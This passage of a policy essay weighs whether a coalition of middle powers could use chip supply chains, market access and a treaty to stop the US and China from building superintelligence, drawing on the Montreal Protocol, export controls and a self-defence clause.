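The countries in the September call fail both tests and have so far asked only for better oversight, although Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes them all as arguably middle powers. The TPNW's members have roughly a fifth of the world's people but only about a tenth of its output.

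Rich countries can easily pass the GDP test, but they need populous partners. India would make this much simpler because it has almost 18 percent of the world's population. However, it has stayed out of all three weapons bans and was not among the first countries to sign the September call. Without India, rich countries would have to persuade several large developing countries to give up some AI services to guard against a danger that mainly worries scientists and campaigners in richer countries.

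The 20 percent tests also don't measure leverage well. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, but it has less than 1 percent of global GDP and about 0.3 percent of the population. Most governments don't recognize it as a state, so it might not be able to sign. A coalition could therefore pass both tests without the supplier that AI companies would find hardest to replace.

### What the developers need from other countries

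The chip supply chain is the best source of leverage because so few companies can do the hardest steps. According to an article in the online magazine Persuasion, TSMC in Taiwan is nearly the only maker of the most advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only one that builds the lithography machines needed to make them. These machines use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on a chip.

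| Resource | Main suppliers outside the United States and China | How quickly developers could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| **Advanced lithography machines** | ASML in the Netherlands, using German optics | Probably many years, though existing machines would keep working |
| **Chip fabrication** | TSMC in Taiwan; Samsung in South Korea | Several years at full scale; TSMC already makes some advanced chips in Arizona |
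| **High-bandwidth memory** | SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea | Partly at once from Micron, an American company; years for the rest |
| **Wafers and specialist chemicals** | Mainly Japan | Months to years, depending on the material and on stocks |
| **Customers** | The EU, Japan, India and other large markets | Partly, through more sales at home |
| **Data-centre sites** | Europe, the Gulf states, Canada and others | Fairly quickly, by building elsewhere |
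| **Capital** | Gulf funds, Norway's state fund and Japanese investors | Fairly quickly for the largest companies; more slowly for companies that still lose money |

The replacement times are rough judgments, because nobody has recently tried to replace most of these supplies at this scale. ASML took about two decades to turn extreme ultraviolet lithography into a reliable product, though a latecomer would have the advantage of knowing it can be done. The Bennett School (2026), a public policy school at Cambridge, says ASML's machines could serve as a "weapon" to keep any country from getting advanced AI chips.

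The Dutch government has already used export controls against China. It has not let ASML ship its extreme ultraviolet lithography machines there since 2019. But it acted under pressure from Washington, and refusing to supply American companies or TSMC would be a very different decision.

China's experience is also the best evidence of what withholding chips can achieve. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the Dutch and Japanese governments have limited exports of chipmaking equipment. Yet Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes the best Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as close to the frontier. The controls have probably slowed China's AI development but have not come close to stopping it. They had loopholes, and Washington relaxed some of the restrictions, so a stricter coalition might do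 better.

Japan's dispute with South Korea in 2019 supports the same conclusion. Japan tightened controls on exports of three materials that Korean chipmakers bought mostly from Japanese companies. The chipmakers used their stocks, found other sources and developed more production at home, and their factories kept running. But Japan had not cut off the supply completely, and the materials were easier to replace than a lithography machine.

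Even a complete cut-off would leave developers with the chips they already own. Suppose an American company has been doubling its stock of chips every year when the supply stops. After one year it would have half the computing power it would otherwise have had, and after two years a quarter. This would be a serious handicap, but its researchers would keep finding ways to use the existing chips better. Withholding new lithography machines would take longer to have any effect, because chip factories would go on using the machines they already have.

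Data-centre sites provide much less leverage. The United States has about 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 percent and the European Union about 5 percent, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal*. A ban on foreign data centres would leave most of this capacity untouched. Foreign investors would also have trouble cutting off funding to American companies. Brookings reports that five of them expect to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, and most of the five have very profitable businesses that can pay for much of it.

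Most earlier plans to use chips as leverage assumed the United States would join the coalition. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), for example, the United States, China and other countries with advanced chip factories would agree on limits and then restrict sales to everyone else. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would have members withhold advanced chips from "compute havens", countries that host AI development without regulating it. MIRI also argues that a coalition can prevent superintelligence without including every country, as long as it controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing.

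A coalition without the United States would have many of the chip factories but few of the chip designs. American companies also make design software, production equipment and important parts of ASML's machines, so the US government could disrupt the coalition's chipmaking too. Middle powers could still help enforce an American–Chinese agreement by closing off compute havens, but they would find it much harder to force the two governments to make one.

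### Why trade limits worked for the ozone layer

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the most encouraging precedent for a treaty that uses trade to attract members. Two years earlier, governments had adopted the Vienna Convention, which set no binding limits on these chemicals. Scientists published their discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole within two months. Nicolas Miailhe concludes from this history, in The Korea Times, that common definitions and a forum can prepare governments to act fast once the evidence is undeniable.

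The protocol's members had to stop importing CFCs from outsiders within a year of it taking effect. A 1990 amendment also required them to stop exporting the chemicals to outsiders from 1993. They later restricted imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. A country that stayed out could therefore lose both its supply of the chemicals and the best markets for its factories. South Korea, which exported many such products, joined in 1992, and the trade limits seem to have been an important reason. An outsider could avoid the limits by showing that it followed the protocol's rules, which suggests that members cared more about compliance than about protecting their own industries.

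But members already controlled most of the market. The protocol could enter into force only after at least 11 countries, together accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. The United States, one of the largest producers, had pushed for strong limits and joined early. If a superintelligence treaty required members to have two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, the other countries could not meet that condition without the United States, which could meet it alone. The middle-power plan avoids this problem by using GDP and population instead, but those don't measure how much of the dangerous activity its members control.

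CFCs were also fairly easy to give up. Industry was finding substitutes, so nobody had to do without refrigeration. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. The trade limits came with help for developing countries that joined. They had an extra ten years to comply, and from 1990 a fund helped them pay for the change. China and India joined after governments agreed to create the fund.

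The more a country expects to gain by staying outside a treaty, the harder it is for trade penalties to change its decision. Suppose, as an invented example, that a country would gain 10 by staying out and would lose 40 if all its foreign trade were cut off. If its losses are proportional to the treaty members' share of its trade, it should join once they account for more than a quarter of that trade. But if a government expects to gain 400 from superintelligence, even losing all its trade would not be enough to make it join. The middle-power plan's researchers acknowledge that once a superpower believes superintelligence is within reach, even complete economic isolation might not stop it.

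The protocol's members could also wait for latecomers, because a few more years of CFC production would do limited harm. Members of a superintelligence treaty might not have that time. Montreal is good evidence that trade restrictions can bring reluctant countries into a treaty when countries that make up most of the market already support it, but not that smaller economies can force the largest economy to give up a technology it values highly.

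### A weaker version that companies might accept

Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr propose a much milder use of market access in a Project Syndicate commentary, which PYMNTS summarizes in *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU would let AI companies into their combined markets only if the companies met common safety requirements, including testing before release and independent audits. Governments would also share laboratories and a system for monitoring incidents, and would agree on red lines before the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

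The named countries have about 29 percent of the world's output and about the same share of its people, so they would pass both of the middle-power plan's tests. They would also ask for much less. An audit costs a company little compared with losing customers in all those countries, and several large AI companies have already accepted outside testing in the Paris declaration. Members would lose services only from companies that refused an audit. If the rules worked, the companies would probably apply them to their American products too, since they would have little reason to build a separate model for each market.

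The EU has the most experience with this approach. According to Brookings, access to the EU market has changed how large American technology companies behave. But companies can also withhold their products, as Meta did in 2024 when it kept a new AI model out of the EU rather than change it, citing uncertain regulation. If many companies did the same, voters might blame their own governments for the missing products.

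The proposal would also do little to stop a company from building superintelligence. A test before release comes after the company has trained the model, and the company could use a dangerous system for its own research without selling it. The rules would therefore have to cover internal use and let auditors inspect systems in development as well as those on sale. A company with a promising route to superintelligence might rather give up the foreign market than comply.

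In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Anton Leicht, an AI policy researcher, calls the pursuit of leverage over American and Chinese development "unrealistic" and wants safety advocates to concentrate on how middle powers use AI. But he recognizes that market rules can affect development, because companies can't feasibly build wholly separate products for one region. That seems a good reason to try LaForge and Orr's proposal, even though it would not be a ban. Better testing could catch dangerous behavior earlier, and governments would learn how to inspect AI companies before they had to enforce anything stricter.

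### American retaliation

Any coalition that withheld chips from American companies should expect the United States to respond. Brookings thinks even an effort by middle powers to develop more AI capacity of their own would probably provoke a reaction. Washington could restrict their supply of advanced processors, tighten the terms of cloud contracts, impose tariffs on semiconductors or use its military relationships to discourage them from taking part.

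The United States has already shown how quickly it can cut off access. In June 2026 a US directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. The company couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. Companies and public agencies in allied countries lost access even though the US was not trying to punish a coalition.

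Many middle powers have also joined Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing AI supply chains, whose 24 signatories include Japan, South Korea and the EU. Brookings describes a draft letter, first reported by Reuters, in which the State Department tells governments they can't combine Pax Silica commitments with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own." The immediate target was a Chinese-led organization, and it isn't clear whether the department sent the letter. But the wording could easily apply to a coalition that planned to withhold chips.

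China can retaliate as well. In the autumn of 2025 the Dutch government took control of decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, and European carmakers warned that they would run short of parts. The Dutch government suspended its order within weeks. The case shows how much damage a superpower can do by withholding even cheap, simple chips like Nexperia's.

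The military problem may be worse than the economic one. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan have the most leverage, and all four depend on the United States for their security. Taiwan relies on American weapons to deter a Chinese invasion and could hardly risk cutting off American chip buyers. NATO's European members stopped even observing meetings on the nuclear ban when the alliance discouraged it, and imposing sanctions on the United States would be a far bigger step.

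Under the middle-power plan, members would face retaliation together and share the losses. Economic losses are easier to share than military ones. For example, Canada and Brazil could buy more Dutch exports, but they couldn't replace American forces withdrawn from Korea.

### What if one supplier gives way?

The United States could deal with the coalition's members separately, offering one country lower tariffs, a defence guarantee or better access to AI, and threatening another. The researchers behind the middle-power plan have accepted that this is a good objection, which they did not have time to address in their first version. They suggest very heavy penalties for members that defect. But heavier penalties could discourage governments from joining at all, and a defector could turn to the United States for help. The researchers also say that governments would ultimately have to be deeply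 convinced of the danger.

The supply chain gives the coalition some protection because making a chip requires every step. If TSMC stopped supplying AI companies, they couldn't make up the loss by buying more lithography machines. Suppose the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan each control a step that developers can't replace, and each independently has a 30 percent chance of holding out against American pressure. The chance that at least one holds out is then about 76 percent.

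In reality those chances are not independent, because if three of the four gave way, the last would face all the pressure alone and would probably give way too. Some of the steps also have partial substitutes, such as Micron's memory chips. Still, a coalition could lose one of its suppliers without losing all its leverage. It would be weaker if Taiwan were the one to defect and no other member controlled a supply that developers needed soon.

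### Middle powers want access to AI

Many governments outside the United States and China worry more about being left behind than about superintelligence itself. Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting the most advanced AI to their economies and governments. A government that follows this advice will rely more on foreign models each year, so cutting off its access to them will do it more harm.

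Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, would use the same leverage for almost the opposite purpose. It proposes that middle powers help the United States beat China and demand guaranteed access to the most advanced AI in return. To make the demand credible, they would have to be ready to sell chips and equipment to China if the United States refused. They could also host data centres, buy large stakes in AI companies and use AI so widely that companies would lose a lot by excluding them.

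Taiwan could offer chips to the United States in exchange for AI access, or withhold them until the United States stopped developing more powerful AI. It would be hard to use the same threat for both purposes, because chips supplied in exchange for access would help build the systems that the middle-power agreement is meant to prevent.

Forethought says middle powers should demand a pause if they see the United States heading for total dominance. But it regards this as a stopgap that Washington might refuse, since pausing means giving up a lot if the risk of losing control is low. It recommends that they then ask for a superintelligence designed to refuse any order to crush them. They would then depend on a promise that, by Forethought's own account, would be very hard to verify.

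Brookings recommends that Europe, Japan and South Korea develop their own AI for factories, hospitals and infrastructure while still working with American companies. It opposes using supply chains as a weapon, arguing that mutual dependence should make everyone more cautious and that presenting it as a means of pressure would cause the confrontation these countries want to avoid. They also still depend on American chips. Noetra, the Japanese project Brookings gives as an example, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors to develop AI for robots.

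Other middle powers might prefer to build advanced AI together. Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* argues that mid-sized economies could challenge the leaders by pooling their resources. Unless its members accepted strict limits, the project would add another competitor to the race.

The middle-power plan's answer to all of this is that access to AI is worth little if the country that supplies it can soon dominate everyone else, or if everyone dies. This is persuasive to a government that already expects superintelligence soon, but one that expects AI to be more like electricity will see it as an argument for giving up real benefits to avoid an imaginary danger. Such a government might still accept LaForge and Orr's conditions, because its hospitals and companies could keep using American models that passed the tests.

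### Could a research project count as an armed attack?

The self-defence provision is the most dangerous part of the middle-power agreement. Article 51 of the UN Charter recognizes a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Governments disagree about whether a state may act before a clearly imminent attack, but training an AI system is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. Treaty members also can't remove a non-member's protection under the Charter by agreeing among themselves that the non-member has forfeited it.

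In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor and claimed self-defence. The UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the strike. A reactor is easier to identify than a dangerous AI project. Satellite images can show a data centre, but not whether the computers inside are running a chatbot or designing a more capable successor.

MIRI's *Summary* of its draft treaty recognizes a similar right, but only for narrow, targeted cyber and military operations against facilities developing superintelligence, and only if other methods fail. It also presents inspections and dispute settlement as ways to avoid a war. Under MIRI's plan, the United States and China would be on the same side, at least at first. In the middle-power version, the target might be one of those two countries, both of which have nuclear weapons.

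The middle-power plan justifies the clause by arguing that nuclear deterrence can produce a stable balance, whereas AI research may not. A country that automates AI research could gain a lead that only grows, so its rivals might have no later chance to respond. The hope is that the threat of force would deter such a country, so that using it would be unnecessary.

But a threat deters only if the other side believes it, and few people would believe that Canada or the Netherlands would bomb a data centre in Texas. The clause would be more useful to states with the forces to act on it. China, for example, could use its language to justify an attack on American computing sites, or the United States could use it against Chinese ones. The coalition would lose very little leverage by leaving the clause out, and cautious governments would find it much easier to sign.

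### Would there be enough time?

The researchers behind the middle-power plan stress that it depends on acting early. They think diplomacy and trade might be enough now, but expect middle powers to need more extreme measures once developers have automated much of AI research. They had earlier warned that middle powers will lose diplomatic leverage as companies in the superpowers automate large parts of the economy. An American company that no longer needed foreign engineers, factories or customers would have less to fear from a foreign embargo. Forethought agrees that waiting weakens middle powers.

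The landmine ban moved unusually quickly, but still took 29 months from Axworthy's invitation in October 1996 to the treaty's entry into force. At the same speed, negotiations that opened in December 2026 would bring a treaty into force in May 2029. The landmine negotiators had a much easier job because they did not have to agree on sanctions against the world's two largest economies.

Some measures could start sooner. Governments can require testing under their own laws, and the countries that license exports of chips and lithography machines could begin sharing records of who buys them. These countries could also agree privately on what would make them stop the supply. None of these steps requires 20 percent of the world to take part, and inspectors could use the records if the United States and China later agreed on limits. Cutting off the supply would be much harder to organize, and its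 effect would depend on how many chips the developers had already installed by then.
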